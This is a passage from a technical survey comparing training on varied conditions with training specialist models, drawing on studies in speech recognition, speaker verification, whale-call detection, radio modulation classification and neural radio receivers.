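Richard Lippmann, Edward Martin and Douglas Paul described the training method in *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Nine people recorded 35 easily confused words, such as "go", "no" and "oh". For each person, the team trained one recogniser on five normally spoken examples of every word, and another on one example each spoken normally, fast, clearly, loudly and with the pitch of a question. Both recognisers had five examples per word, so the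 difference between them came from the variety of the speech rather than the amount of data. The table gives the percentage of words each got wrong.

| Test speech | Trained on normal speech | Trained on five styles |
|---|---|---|
| The five training styles | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| Normal speech and six untrained conditions | 20.7 | 9.8 |

The six untrained conditions were slow, soft and angry speech, speech with noise in the headphones, and speech during an easier and a harder manual task. Multi-style training roughly halved the average error rate across these conditions and normal speech, which both recognisers had trained on. Lippmann's team attributed part of the improvement to similarities between trained and untrained conditions, such as the close resemblance between loud speech and speech in noise. No recogniser was trained specifically for any of the six conditions, so the gap between multi-style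 and specialised training is unknown.

Multi-style training also reduced the errors on normal speech, where the specialist should have had the advantage. The two recognisers did about equally well on recordings from the first session, but the multi-style one did better on those from later weeks. People's normal speech varies from day to day, and the specialist had trained on normal speech from a single day.

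The sensor classifier had only one reading, but a spoken word provides many measurements, some of which change less than others with the style of speaking. Lippmann's team found that the multi-style recogniser had learned wider distributions for the measurements that varied between styles, and so gave them less weight. Multi-style training also helped a more advanced recogniser, reducing its error rate from 3.2% to 1.4%.

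### Google's pooled recogniser of 2018

Huang and colleagues compared speech from three mobile devices using word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser skips, inserts or gets wrong, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off" and the recogniser writes "turn lights of", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the rate is two errors in four words, or 50%. Extra words can push it above 100%. Because a lower rate is better, the gain from mixing is now the rival specialist's error minus the mixed model's, and the other two measurements are reversed in the same way.

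Narayanan, Misra and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Domain-Invariant Speech Recognition via Large Scale Training*, compared specialised models with a mixed model at Google. Later recognisers have different designs and more data, but this experiment allows all three measurements. The team pooled about 162,000 hours of English speech. YouTube videos supplied 117,000 hours, dictation 18,000, voice search 16,000 and smart speakers 8,000, while call centres and other kinds of search supplied about 1,000 each. The team kept a seventh source, telephone conversations, out of the pool. All the models used the same language model, which judges which word sequences are likely, so the differences come from the network that processes the sound. The table shows word error rates in per cent.

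| Test speech | Voice search and dictation specialist | Call-centre specialist | YouTube specialist | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search | 10.5 | 98.6 | 16.3 | 10.2 |
| Dictation | 7.7 | 97.8 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Dictation at telephone sampling rate | 8.2 | 24.1 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Call centre | 25.4 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| YouTube | 54.9 | 97.2 | 15.9 | 16.3 |
| Telephone conversations (unseen) | 31.4 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 20.9 |

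The call-centre specialist got nearly every word of voice search wrong, mostly because it had never received the higher frequencies in those recordings. Voice-search recordings contain 16,000 measurements of the sound per second, while call-centre recordings contain 8,000, too few to preserve those frequencies. When the team reduced the dictation recordings to 8,000 measurements per second, the specialist's error on them fell from 97.8% to 24.1%. The other models had trained on both rates, because the team lowered the rate of a random half of their recordings.

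Engineers can sometimes remove this kind of mismatch without mixing. In *Multi-Style Training for South African Call Centre Audio*, Heymans, Davel and van Heerden (2022) trained a recogniser on full-rate audiobooks and tested it on audiobooks compressed the way call centres store their calls. Its error rate was 19.3%. Lowering the rate of the training recordings reduced this to 11.4%, and training on compressed recordings at the lower rate reduced it only slightly further, to 11.2%.

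In Google's table, the mixed model's error rate is lower than the specialist's by 0.3 points on voice search (10.2 against 10.5), 0.1 on dictation and 4.1 on call-centre speech, but higher by 0.4 on YouTube. The large advantage on call-centre speech reflects a weak specialist, which was trained on only about 1,000 hours of data and did no better on that speech than the YouTube model.

On telephone conversations, which were absent from its training data, the mixed-condition model made 20.9% errors. The best specialist trained on other kinds of recording made 24.2%, or 3.3 points more, and the worst made 10.5 points more than the mixed model. A specialist trained on 700 hours of telephone conversations made 13.5% errors, 7.4 points fewer than the mixed model. Mixing thus closed about 31% of the gap between the best of the other specialists and the telephone specialist.

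The best competing model was trained on YouTube, which holds many kinds of recording, so it was hardly a specialist and had already benefited from variety. Narayanan and colleagues measured how closely each source resembled the telephone conversations, using 50 recordings from each. Call-centre speech was the closest, followed by YouTube, but the YouTube model made fewer errors than the call-centre model, probably because it had more than 100 times as much data. The mixed model had even more data, so this experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of amount.

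### Fine-tuning with ten hours of the new condition

The team then fine-tuned both the mixed model and the voice search and dictation specialist on telephone conversations. The table gives the word error rates on other telephone conversations.

| Hours of telephone speech | 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed model, fine-tuned | 20.9 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| Voice search and dictation specialist, fine-tuned | 31.4 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 13.0 | 10.9 |
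| New network | | | | | 13.5 |

The mixed model needed ten hours of telephone speech to match a network trained from scratch on 700 hours, while the specialist needed about 100. The specialist trailed the mixed model by 10.5 points with no telephone data, 3.1 points with ten hours and 0.8 points with 700, so varied training data helps most when an engineer can collect only a little data from the new condition.

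The target specialist was a weak baseline, because 700 hours is little data for training a recogniser from scratch. The mixed model reached 10.1% after fine-tuning on the same 700 hours. Measured against that score, the mixed model's gap before fine-tuning was 10.8 points instead of 7.4.

Narayanan and colleagues fine-tuned only one specialist, the one that did worst on telephone speech. Starting from the YouTube model would have been a harder test of whether the rest of the pool mattered. Fine-tuning also made the models worse on the other kinds of speech. The team mentions, without figures, that adding the telephone recordings to the pool and training on everything avoided this.

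### Adding noise and compression to the pool

Google's engineers also simulated background noise. For each recording, they randomly chose a virtual room, the position of the microphone and up to four noise sources. They tried this first on a smaller pool of voice search, dictation and other search, then on the full pool.

| Test speech | Smaller pool | Smaller pool with noise | Full pool | Full pool with noise |
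|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Voice search with noise | 17.7 | 12.3 | 15.6 | 13.9 |
| Dictation | 7.7 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Dictation with noise | 30.6 | 12.3 | 24.5 | 15.5 |

In the smaller pool, the simulated noise barely raised the error on clean speech and cut errors on noisy dictation by 60%. In the full pool, it raised the error on clean voice search by one percentage point and on the unseen telephone conversations from 20.9% to 22.3%. It also helped less with noisy speech than in the smaller pool.

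Narayanan and colleagues give two reasons. First, they added noise only to the cleaner sources (voice search, dictation and call-centre speech), which make up about 35,000 of the 162,000 hours. The mixed model was therefore trained on fewer such recordings, clean or noisy, than a model trained on the smaller pool. Second, the mixed model had to handle differences in application, noise and sampling rate at once. The team didn't test these reasons separately. A larger network might have done better, as larger speech-cleaning networks did in Gonzalez and colleagues' experiments, but all of Google's models were the same size.

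Training on the full pool gave some protection against noise even without simulated noise. Noisy speech was an unseen condition of sorts for models trained without it, and the full pool beat the smaller one by 2.1 points on noisy voice search and 6.1 points on noisy dictation. The gaps to the smaller pool trained with simulated noise were 3.3 and 12.2 points.

Simulated compression gave weaker evidence of transfer to unseen conditions. The team trained on speech compressed with MP3 and AAC at several strengths, then tested on two other formats and an MP3 strength between those used in training. Errors fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points, but they also fell by 0.5 points on uncompressed speech. Without this training, the three unseen kinds of compression had raised errors by at most 0.3 points, so there was little to correct.

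### Simulated rooms and real ones

VOiCES is used to test recognisers trained on simulated conditions against real ones. It consists of LibriSpeech recordings that were played aloud in four rooms and re-recorded, sometimes with music, television or chatter in the background. LibriSpeech is a collection of about 1,000 hours of people reading audiobooks. In *pMCT*, Peso Parada, Dobrowolska and colleagues (2022) trained recognisers on 960 hours of it in three ways. The first used the original recordings. The second added echoes measured in real rooms and noise from a sound library. The third, patched multi-condition training, cut each recording into pieces and randomly left each piece clean or distorted it, so one sentence could switch between the two.

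| Training recordings | Clean audiobooks | VOiCES |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.74 | 33.30 |
| With echo and noise | 2.65 | 12.86 |
| Patched | 2.41 | 9.89 |

Training on simulated conditions removed about 60% of the errors in the real rooms, and patching removed about 70%. Neither raised the errors on clean audiobooks. All three recognisers trained on the same speech, so the improvement came from the added conditions, which were chosen with echoing, noisy rooms in mind, rather than from extra speakers or sentences. Patching's advantage over ordinary mixing also depended on the training recipe. When the team distorted only a fifth of the training data, the two methods had almost the same error rate on VOiCES, 13.09% with patching and 13.15% with ordinary mixing.

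Peso Parada's team did not train a target specialist, but Heymans and colleagues did, in a smaller experiment. They used 100 hours of compressed audiobooks and tested on speech with noise added at an SNR of 5 decibels. The error rate was 28.1% for a recogniser trained without noise and 19.8% for a target specialist trained with noise from the same collection as the test noise. Other recognisers were each trained at a single SNR, with noise from a different collection.

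| Training noise from the other collection | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 decibels | 26.6 |
| 15 decibels | 23.3 |
| 10 decibels | 27.3 |
| 5 decibels | 29.3 |

Training at the same SNR as the test gave the worst result, worse than training without noise. The team explains that the two collections spread their energy differently over the recordings, so equal SNRs don't mean equally hard speech. Training at 15 decibels gained 4.8 points and left a gap of 3.6, but the team could pick that level only because it had speech with the test noise to try it on. Choosing one of the four levels at random would have gained 1.4 points on average. Changing the speed and volume of the recordings didn't help, even when the extra copies quadrupled the data, because those changes had little to do with the difference between training and test.

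### Recognising a voice in a new condition

A speaker verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. It scores each pair of recordings and accepts those that score above a threshold. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer, 2021) describes a problem much like the sensor's shifting offset. In a new condition, such as another language or a more distant microphone, the scores shift. The system still tends to score matching pairs higher than non-matching ones, but the old threshold no longer fits, and the decisions can be worse than random.

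The team trained two versions of the last stage of such a system, which turns numerical summaries of two recordings into a score. One version trained on six groups of recordings and the other only on Voxceleb, a collection of celebrity speech from online videos. The mixed version was 16% worse on tests similar to Voxceleb, by a measure that penalises confident mistakes, but better by much larger margins on all the other test groups. The comparison probably understates the weakness of specialised training on other recordings, because both versions used summaries from a network trained on several collections.

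Voxceleb supplied half of the speakers, and the mixed system did better when every training batch held equal numbers of speakers from each group. The choice of when to stop training also mattered. The system's performance on new speakers from familiar conditions improved smoothly, but on two unfamiliar collections it fluctuated sharply from one update to the next. The version that did best on familiar conditions did extremely badly on the unfamiliar ones, so Ferrer and colleagues also used the two unfamiliar collections to choose a version. Adding those collections to the training data instead made the final test results worse. For an engineer with a few extra conditions, holding some out to decide when to stop may therefore help more than training on all of them.

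The remedy is also similar to the sensor's. The team added a stage that estimates the recording condition from the recordings themselves and adjusts the score accordingly. The adjusted system and the ordinary one were trained on the same varied pool, but the adjusted system did better on every final test, by up to 85%. In this case, varied training data helped much more when the system could distinguish the conditions.

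### Whisper and the web

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet. They tested it on standard collections without fine-tuning on any. A recogniser trained on LibriSpeech had about the same error rate as Whisper on LibriSpeech, but Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average on the other collections.

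OpenAI acknowledges that Whisper does not beat models that specialise in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The best specialist had reached an error rate of 1.4% by 2021, and the second version of Whisper's largest model scores 2.7%, so the loss from mixing was 1.3 points. Whisper makes nearly twice as many errors, but this matters little to someone who needs transcripts of anything other than audiobooks. Radford and colleagues also point out that comparisons between specialists and people are lopsided, because specialists are tested on the kind of speech they trained on, while people usually get little or no practice on it. LibriSpeech specialists match or beat a person on LibriSpeech but make about twice as many errors as a person on other collections.

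The scoring may favour Whisper slightly. The style for contractions and numbers varies between collections, and a model that has never seen a collection's style would lose points for harmless differences. Radford's team therefore standardised the text before counting errors, which cut some error rates by up to half. But they warn that they developed this step while looking at Whisper's output.

OpenAI did not release Whisper's training data. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) built an open counterpart from a million hours of English audio. Their largest model has an average error rate of 12.6% over 14 collections, compared with 11.7% for the third version of Whisper's largest model. Like Whisper, their models cope better with other collections than recognisers trained only on LibriSpeech do.

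More web data did not always improve these recognisers, which benefited from varied sound but not from transcripts of varied quality. Ngo and colleagues trained their smallest model on two million hours of English without checking transcript quality, and its error rate was 37.2%. Removing recordings whose transcripts repeated lines, often a sign of machine-made text, shrank the pool by 40% and lowered the error rate to 22.7%.

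Broad training hasn't made speech recognition equally accurate in all conditions. The third version of Whisper's largest model has an error rate of 2.0% on clean LibriSpeech, 16.0% on meetings recorded through headsets and 34.2% on meetings recorded with a single distant microphone. Some of that difference may arise because some of the speech is harder to recognise.

Fine-tuning is still useful for conditions that the web covers poorly, such as whispering. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the third version of Whisper for whispered speech reduced the share of wrong characters from 18.9% to 6.7% on whispered speech, and from 4.0% to 1.6% on normal speech from the same collection.

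Such improvements don't always carry over to other recordings. In *RO-N3WS* (2026), a small version of Whisper fine-tuned on Romanian read speech beat the large version without fine-tuning on one set of Romanian broadcasts, but on children's stories its error rate was 21.0%, against 10.9% for the large model. The large model has about six times as many parameters, which may explain part of that difference. In *TidyVoice* (2026), fine-tuning speaker verification models on read speech in many languages improved results on some conversational recordings and slightly worsened them on recordings from uncontrolled settings.

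### Which kind of specialisation helps most

*Ranking the Impact of Contextual Specialization in Neural Speech Enhancement* (Leer, Feldt and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to specialise networks that remove noise from speech, for use in devices such as hearing aids. These networks are not classifiers, and their scores measure the quality of the cleaned sound instead of the share of right answers.

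The team trained generalist models on 100 hours of noisy speech, then fine-tuned copies of them on ten hours each. Each copy specialised in one speaker, one noisy place, one signal-to-noise ratio, one gender, or one speaker in one place. The table shows the improvement over the unprocessed sound, in decibels, for three sizes of one network design.

| Parameters | Generalist | One SNR | One gender | One place | One speaker | One speaker in one place |
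|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 9.45 | 9.57 | 9.71 | 9.93 | 10.50 | 11.02 |
| About 100,000 | 10.80 | 11.07 | 11.00 | 11.10 | 11.57 | 11.94 |
| About 1 million | 11.29 | 11.62 | 11.46 | 11.58 | 12.04 | 12.28 |

Specialising in a speaker helped far more than specialising in a gender, a place or an SNR, and this held for the other designs too. Combining speaker and place helped most. With this specialisation, the smallest network did better than a generalist ten times its size. The advantage shrank from 1.57 decibels for the smallest network to 0.99 for the largest, so training on mixed conditions hurts a small model more.

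These figures are upper limits, because the team always knew which specialist to use. The generalist had trained on every speaker and place in the test, though with different sentences and stretches of noise. The experiment therefore measures the loss from mixing and does not test how the specialists would do with a new speaker or place. Across all nine networks, specialising in one SNR gained only 0.1 to 0.4 decibels, compared with 0.7 to 1.3 for one speaker. Leer and colleagues found that specialising in both speaker and place helped most when the noise was loudest.

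## Radio and underwater signals at different noise levels

An engineer can set the noise in a radio signal to an exact number of decibels, or sort sound recordings by how noisy they are. Accents and drawing styles can't be controlled or ranked this way, so experiments on noise level produce the cleanest train-test matrices. Because noise levels lie on a single scale, these experiments also show how accuracy changes as the test condition moves further from the training condition.

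### Whale calls of three strengths

Jean-Labadye and colleagues used 400 hours of sound from a microphone moored off the Kerguelen Plateau in the Southern Ocean, in which experts had marked the calls of blue and fin whales. They cut the sound into five-second pieces and split those containing a call into three equal groups by SNR, with boundaries at about −8.7 and −4.0 decibels. They then built four training sets, one from each group and one with equal numbers from all three. Every set had 6,996 pieces with a call and as many without, so the sets differed only in the SNR of their calls.

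The team trained small detectors to separate calls from background. Each detector was a weighted sum of the numbers that a foundation model with fixed parameters produced for a piece of sound. They tried four foundation models, and the scores below come from the best one.

The scores are average precisions. To calculate one, a program sorts the pieces from the highest detector score to the lowest. At each piece that contains a call, it calculates the precision, which is the share of pieces up to and including that one that contain calls. The average precision is the mean of these values. If a list has two calls, ranked first and fourth, the precisions are 1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Ranking the pieces at random would give about 0.06 here, because just under 6% of the test pieces contain a call.

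| Training calls | Faint test | Medium test | Loud test | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud only | 0.094 | 0.129 | 0.421 | 0.200 |
| Equal mix of all three | 0.105 | 0.137 | 0.382 | 0.195 |

The detector trained on loud calls scored 0.094 on faint calls, the lowest of the four detectors, while the one trained on faint calls scored 0.115. Across all four foundation models, detectors scored 0.049 higher when the training and test levels matched, after adjusting for some tests being easier and some training sets being better overall. Detectors tested one level away from their training calls also scored 0.047 higher than those tested two levels away.

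Mixed training scored 0.022 higher than the average of the three specialists, but it did not beat the best one, the loud-call detector. Averaged over the faint, medium and loud tests, that detector scores 0.215 in the table and the mixed detector 0.208. The team therefore describes mixed training as moving performance towards faint calls without improving it overall.

The mixed detector had trained on every noise level, so no test condition was new to it, and the experiment measures the loss from mixing, which was 0.039 on loud calls and 0.010 on faint ones. Most calls in a continuous recording are distant and faint, and on these the mixed detector has a small advantage over the loud-call detector. The team points out that benchmarks are more likely to report the 0.421 figure.

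The strength of the test calls affected scores more than the choice of foundation model did. Average scores differed by 0.139 between the easiest and hardest tests and by 0.062 between the best and worst models.

### Naming the format of a radio signal

A modulation format is a scheme for carrying data by changing the strength, phase or frequency of a radio wave. 8PSK uses eight phases, while 16-QAM and 64-QAM use 16 and 64 combinations of strength and phase. A format with more combinations carries more data, but the combinations are closer together, so less noise is enough to make them hard to tell apart.

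Automatic modulation classification identifies the modulation format of a received signal from the signal alone. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Automatic Modulation Classification Scheme Based on Isolation Distributional Kernel*, trace it to military efforts to decipher intercepted messages. It is also used in civilian networks whose transmitters change format as reception changes, where it saves the airtime needed to announce the format.

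Li and colleagues tested whether it helps to train on signals noisier than those expected in use. They trained five classifiers, two of them neural networks, on 5,000 signals in ten formats. One training set had SNRs from 10 to 20 decibels and another from 0 to 20, while every test signal was between 10 and 20. The classifiers trained on the wider range always did worse. Li and colleagues concluded that an engineer can't simply train on every possible condition.

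Scholl (2022), in *RF Signal Classification with Synthetic Training Data and its Real-World Performance*, used 120,000 computer-generated examples to train networks to recognise 20 types of shortwave signal, such as Morse code, radio fax and AM broadcasts. He then tested them on real signals recorded through a receiver at a Dutch university. Networks trained at signal-to-noise ratios of 5 to 25 decibels did better than networks trained without noise, even on signals below 5 decibels. Widening the training range to between −15 and 25 decibels further improved accuracy on weak signals and slightly improved it on strong ones.

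Jafarigol, Alaghband and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML-Based Automatic Modulation Recognition*, first trained a network on signals between 0 and 18 decibels, then retrained the same design each time they added weaker signals, down to −20 decibels. They tested each version on signals below 0 decibels, above 0 decibels and across the whole range. Training only on strong signals gave the best accuracy on strong signals. Training on signals from −18 to 18 decibels, which leaves out only the weakest level, gave the highest overall accuracy, 63%.

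Wang, Ju and colleagues (2019) went furthest towards specialisation in *Efficient Training of Deep Classifiers for Wireless Source Identification*. Their data contained signals in ten formats at 20 signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs), from −20 to 18 decibels in steps of 2. They trained a separate network for each SNR, using the 5% of the data at that SNR, and one network on all the data. The specialised networks averaged 60.5% accuracy, each at its own SNR, and the mixed network averaged 63.0%. The specialised networks were usually better at low SNR and the mixed network at high SNR.

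| Study | Narrow training | Wide training | Better on weak signals | Better on strong signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 10 to 20 dB | 0 to 20 dB | not tested | Narrow |
| Scholl | 5 to 25 dB | −15 to 25 dB | Wide | Wide, slightly |
| Jafarigol and colleagues | 0 to 18 dB | −18 to 18 dB | Wide | Narrow |
| Wang and colleagues | Test level only | −20 to 18 dB | Narrow | Wide |

### Three explanations for the conflict

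The amount of training data explains part of the disagreement. In Li and colleagues' experiment, both training sets had 5,000 signals, so the weaker signals in the wide set took the place of useful ones. If the signals were spread evenly over the wide range in steps of 2 decibels, only about 2,700 fell between 10 and 20 decibels. Doubling the wide set to 10,000 signals improved accuracy. Scholl's wide set also had fewer strong signals than his narrow one, but probably still around 60,000.

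Wang and colleagues checked this more directly. They trained a mixed network on 12.5% of the data, spread evenly over all 20 SNR levels. It had two and a half times as much data as each specialist, but only an eighth as much at any one level as the specialist for that level, and it was less accurate than the specialists at every level. The mixed network overtook the specialists at high SNR only when it trained on the full dataset, 20 times as much data as each specialist had.

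Jafarigol and colleagues found that a wide training set gave lower accuracy on strong signals than a narrow one, even though it contained all the narrow set's strong signals as well as weak ones. The amount of data alone therefore can't explain the result. They suggest that very noisy data limits how well a network learns useful features. Training reduces the average error over all examples, and at −20 decibels much of the error can't be removed because noise hides the signal's format. All nine network designs they compared scored below 30% between −20 and −12 decibels.

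Wang and colleagues also tested training on a few selected noise levels. For each test level, their program adds training levels one at a time, keeping a level if it improves accuracy on held-back data and stopping when the improvement becomes small. It usually chose three to five of the 20 levels, and networks trained on those matched or beat the network trained on all 20 at every test level. At 8 decibels, adding signals from 10 decibels removed much of the confusion between 16-QAM and 64-QAM. For very noisy tests, adding signals with a much higher SNR rarely helped. Training on a few neighbouring levels can therefore work better than training on either one level or the full range, which would also explain why narrow training won on strong signals in two of the four studies.

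Model size is a weaker explanation. Scholl's network had about 550,000 parameters and the one Jafarigol and colleagues retrained had about 406,000, but their results for strong signals conflict. Size also predicted accuracy poorly among the nine designs. The largest, with 1.8 million parameters, scored 47%, and one with 122,000 scored 55%. None of the four studies tested the effect of size properly, by varying it while holding the range of noise levels fixed.

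Scholl also trained on synthetic signals and tested on real ones, whereas the other three studies drew both from the same collection. The real signals had faded and echoed on their way through the upper atmosphere, and neither training set in the table included these effects. Extra noise in training may have taught the network to rely less on fine details that the atmosphere distorts, much as noise training helped image networks with some kinds of blur. Scholl's best results, up to 95% at high SNR, came after he added simulated fading and receiver filters to the training signals. The exact settings of the fading simulator hardly mattered.

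### Can a network tell how noisy its input is?

If a classifier can estimate the noise level from the signal, it can adjust its decision, as the sensor classifier could when a second output reported the offset. A trained modulation network seems to contain this information. *Classification of Radio Signals Using Truncated Gaussian Discriminant Analysis*, a 2020 paper, estimated SNR from the internal values of such a network. The estimates were within 5 decibels of the truth at least 98% of the time and were most accurate for noisy signals.

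Classifiers that use a few hand-designed measurements have less information to work with. *The Importance of Being Earnest* (2018) used a support vector machine, which is not a neural network. When trained only on signals at 10 decibels, it did much worse at other levels than when trained on signals from 0 to 20 decibels. All of its measurements changed with the signal-to-noise ratio, so a boundary that was correct at one level was wrong at another. *LinksIQ* (2020) shows that the choice of measurements can decide whether mixing noise levels in training works. It compared a separate classifier for each level with one classifier trained on 11 levels together. Mixing greatly reduced accuracy at every level with one standard set of statistics, but did not reduce it with the paper's own measurements.

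Training on mixed noise levels can reduce accuracy even when a network can infer the level from its input. The network of Jafarigol and colleagues received the raw signal and could presumably have worked out the signal-to-noise ratio, but it still lost accuracy on strong signals. Learning a different rule for each level takes data and parameters, even when the level is easy to recognise.

### When the noise level doesn't change the best rule

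One model could classify Huang and colleagues' two vowels at every noise level if the boundary between them stayed in the same place. Whether the best rule stays the same across noise levels depends on the task and can be worked out with a little mathematics.

Suppose the noise has power *N* and follows a bell curve. For a received value *y*, the likelihood of a modulation format is proportional to

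exp(−|*y* − *x*|²/*N*), averaged over the format's allowed points *x*.

The best classifier multiplies these averages over all the received values and picks the format with the largest product. Because *N* is inside an average, changing it can change which format the classifier picks. *Computationally Efficient Modulation Level Classification Based on Probability Distribution Distance Functions* (2010) found this kind of classifier very sensitive to errors in *N*. The results of simpler methods that compare the received values with stored distributions changed by less than 10%.

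Suppose there are only two possible signals, *v*₀ and *v*₁, and the receiver has learnt both. The best choice is the one with the larger exp(−|*y* − *v*|²/*N*), which is always the one closer to *y*, whatever the noise power *N*. Specialists for different noise levels would therefore all be learning the same rule, and cleaner examples would determine that rule more precisely.

An experiment in *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (Letizia, 2024) comes close to this second case. The transmitter sends a bit over a household power line by switching its end between a short circuit and an open circuit, which changes the voltage measured at the receiver's end. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units classifies the voltages at 1,569 frequencies as "short" or "open".

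On a single power line, Letizia trained a separate network for every SNR, and also one network at 20 decibels only, which he then used at all levels. The 20-decibel network always made fewer errors, including at noise levels it had never seen. Letizia attributes this to overfitting. Each network had at most 500 training examples for well over 100,000 weights, and those trained on noisy signals fitted the noise. The 20-decibel network needed a signal at most 1 decibel stronger to match the error rate of an ideal receiver that knows the electrical properties of the line.

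A specialist trained on another condition therefore beat the one trained on the target condition, as in some of González's simulations. The result depends on limited data as well as on the task, since with unlimited examples the networks trained on noisy signals should have found the same rule.

The advantage shrank when Letizia trained networks on 15 power lines together. The network trained at 20 decibels was still better at low SNR, but the separate networks for each level were better at high SNR. With several lines, the receiver does not know which line it is on, so the best rule depends on the noise again. A single network for all 15 lines also needed a signal up to 7 decibels stronger, about five times the power, to match the error rate of a network trained for one line.

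The 7-decibel loss from mixing is large, even though all the lines were in the training data. Letizia had chosen lines on which the two switch positions were easy to tell apart, so a more varied set might have increased the loss. But he used the same 100-unit network for one line and for 15. A larger network might have reduced the loss, though he didn't test this.

### A bank of specialists with a selector

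Wang and colleagues assumed the receiver can estimate each signal's SNR and use the matching specialist. Training all 20 specialists took about 1,000 seconds, compared with 1,320 seconds for the mixed network, and separate machines can train the specialists in parallel.

To test the effect of a wrong estimate of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the team ran networks on signals 2 or 4 decibels away from their training level. Networks trained on signals cleaner than the test signals almost always did better than networks trained on signals noisier by the same amount. An engineer who knows only a range for the SNR should therefore choose the network trained at the upper end of that range. A wrong estimate did less damage in an easier task, recognising which of 15 Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and Zigbee channels a signal is on. The team also found that overestimating the SNR was better than underestimating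 it on a larger dataset with 24 formats.

The whale detectors fit this pattern. The loud-call detector scored 18% below the faint-call one on faint calls, and the faint-call detector scored 57% below the loud-call one on loud calls. Li and colleagues found the same with radio signals. They trained five classifiers at 15 decibels and tested them at 20, where the signals are cleaner and should be easier to classify, but four became less accurate. One of the neural networks began to mistake the 8PSK format for 16APSK, an error it didn't make at 15 decibels.

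The fifth classifier kept training while in use. After each batch of 100 signals it received the correct formats and adjusted itself, and it was the only one that improved when the noise fell. When the test signals were cleaner than the training signals, it started slightly behind one of the neural networks and overtook it after a few batches. Training during use avoids having to choose a specialist, but a receiver listening to unknown transmitters would rarely have the correct formats to train on.

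A network can learn to estimate the SNR and choose a specialist together, rather than in separate steps. *MoE-AMC* (2023) combines a specialist for strong signals with one for weak signals, and a small gating network outputs the probability that a signal is strong. The whole system was trained using only the correct formats as labels, and the gating network learnt to separate strong from weak signals without SNR labels. *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (Yu, Chen and Kuo, 2026) blends the predictions of several classifiers according to the estimated SNR, which should reduce the effect of an estimate that falls on the wrong side of a boundary between two specialists.

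### Satellite receivers that choose between twelve specialists

The most thorough recent test of a selector varies the transmitter's surroundings instead of the noise level. *Towards Deployable Learned Receivers for Non-Terrestrial Networks* (Düe, Haddad and colleagues, 2026) simulates a satellite that receives signals from people on the ground. Its networks classify each transmitted bit as 0 or 1. They all take the noise power as an input and train on SNRs from −15 to 10 decibels, so they are all mixed models with respect to noise.

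The team defined 12 conditions by combining four settings for the sender (dense urban, urban, suburban, or a random mix of the three) with three states of the direct path to the satellite (always clear, always blocked, or blocked as often as it would be in reality). They trained one network per condition and tested each network on all 12, measuring the SNR it needed to keep errors to one bit in a thousand.

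Matching the training condition to the test condition often didn't give the best result. The networks trained on blocked paths were the best or close to it in most conditions, including those with a clear path. On the mixture of all areas that a satellite would face, the network trained on that mixture did worst of the models compared, and the best single network had trained only on suburban senders with blocked paths.

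According to the team, the overall error rate stops falling, however strong the signal, because the network still makes errors on the suburban blocked signals. These signals are unusual and hard to decode, and they make up only about 1.7% of the realistic mixture, so training on the mixture hardly improves the network on them. They seem to have needed a larger share of the training than they have in the mixture.

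A mixed network with 2.2 times as many parameters did better but still stopped improving at high SNR, so model size explains only part of the loss from mixing here.

The selector worked better than the larger network. It takes up 67 kilobytes, compared with 17.4 megabytes for each specialist, and learns to predict which specialist will make the smallest error on the incoming signal. The team simulated a perfect selector by checking every specialist's output against the true bits. The trained selector came within about 0.25 decibels of it, and the best single network within about 0.5. Choosing between three specialists, all trained on blocked paths, was almost as good as choosing between 12 and needed a quarter of the storage. Running all the specialists and combining their outputs did worse than selecting one, which the team attributes to the small size of the combining network.

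The selector outperforms the best single network by only a quarter of a decibel, or about 6% in signal power. A designer short of storage could reasonably use that network, the suburban blocked-path one, alone. But identifying it as the best required testing every network under every condition.

### Fine-tuning a phone network's receiver to its site

Mobile base stations stay in one place, so an engineer can specialise a receiver for its site. In *Site-Specific Finetuning of Neural Receivers with Real-World 5G NR Measurements*, Baytekin, Wiesmayr and colleagues (2026) took a mixed model, a receiver trained on randomly generated radio conditions, and fine-tuned it on signals from real phones in a small laboratory or on an office floor. Fine-tuning roughly halved the share of data blocks with errors. In the laboratory, the improvement matched that from strengthening the signal by 1.05 to 1.26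 decibels, depending on network depth.

The fine-tuned receivers also improved at sites they hadn't trained on. The laboratory version did better on the office floor, the office version did better in the laboratory, and both did better outdoors with a phone on a flying drone. Fine-tuning with a Samsung phone helped just as much when the receiver was used with an iPhone. This suggests that much of the gain came from replacing simulated signals with real ones rather than from learning the details of one room.

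Wiesmayr, Baytekin and colleagues returned to the same laboratory more than six months later for a follow-up, *On the Impact of Site-Specific Training for a Real-World 5G NR System* (2026). Receivers fine-tuned on data from the same visit as the test did best, but those fine-tuned on data from the other visit still beat the original mixed receiver. One receiver fine-tuned for both one stream of data and two simultaneous streams nearly matched a separate receiver for each.

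The number of parameters limited how much a receiver could gain from specialising. Specialising cut the block error rate of a receiver with about 2,500 parameters from 35.1% to 23.7% in the laboratory and from 46.3% to 24.0% on the office floor. A receiver with only 30 parameters, built around a conventional decoding method, barely improved. *FM-Receiver* (2026) tested a much more general receiver in four sizes. Beyond a certain size, its performance on unfamiliar radio conditions depended on the amount and variety of the training data, and improved with more types of radio channel and frequency bands.

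## Variety against amount of data

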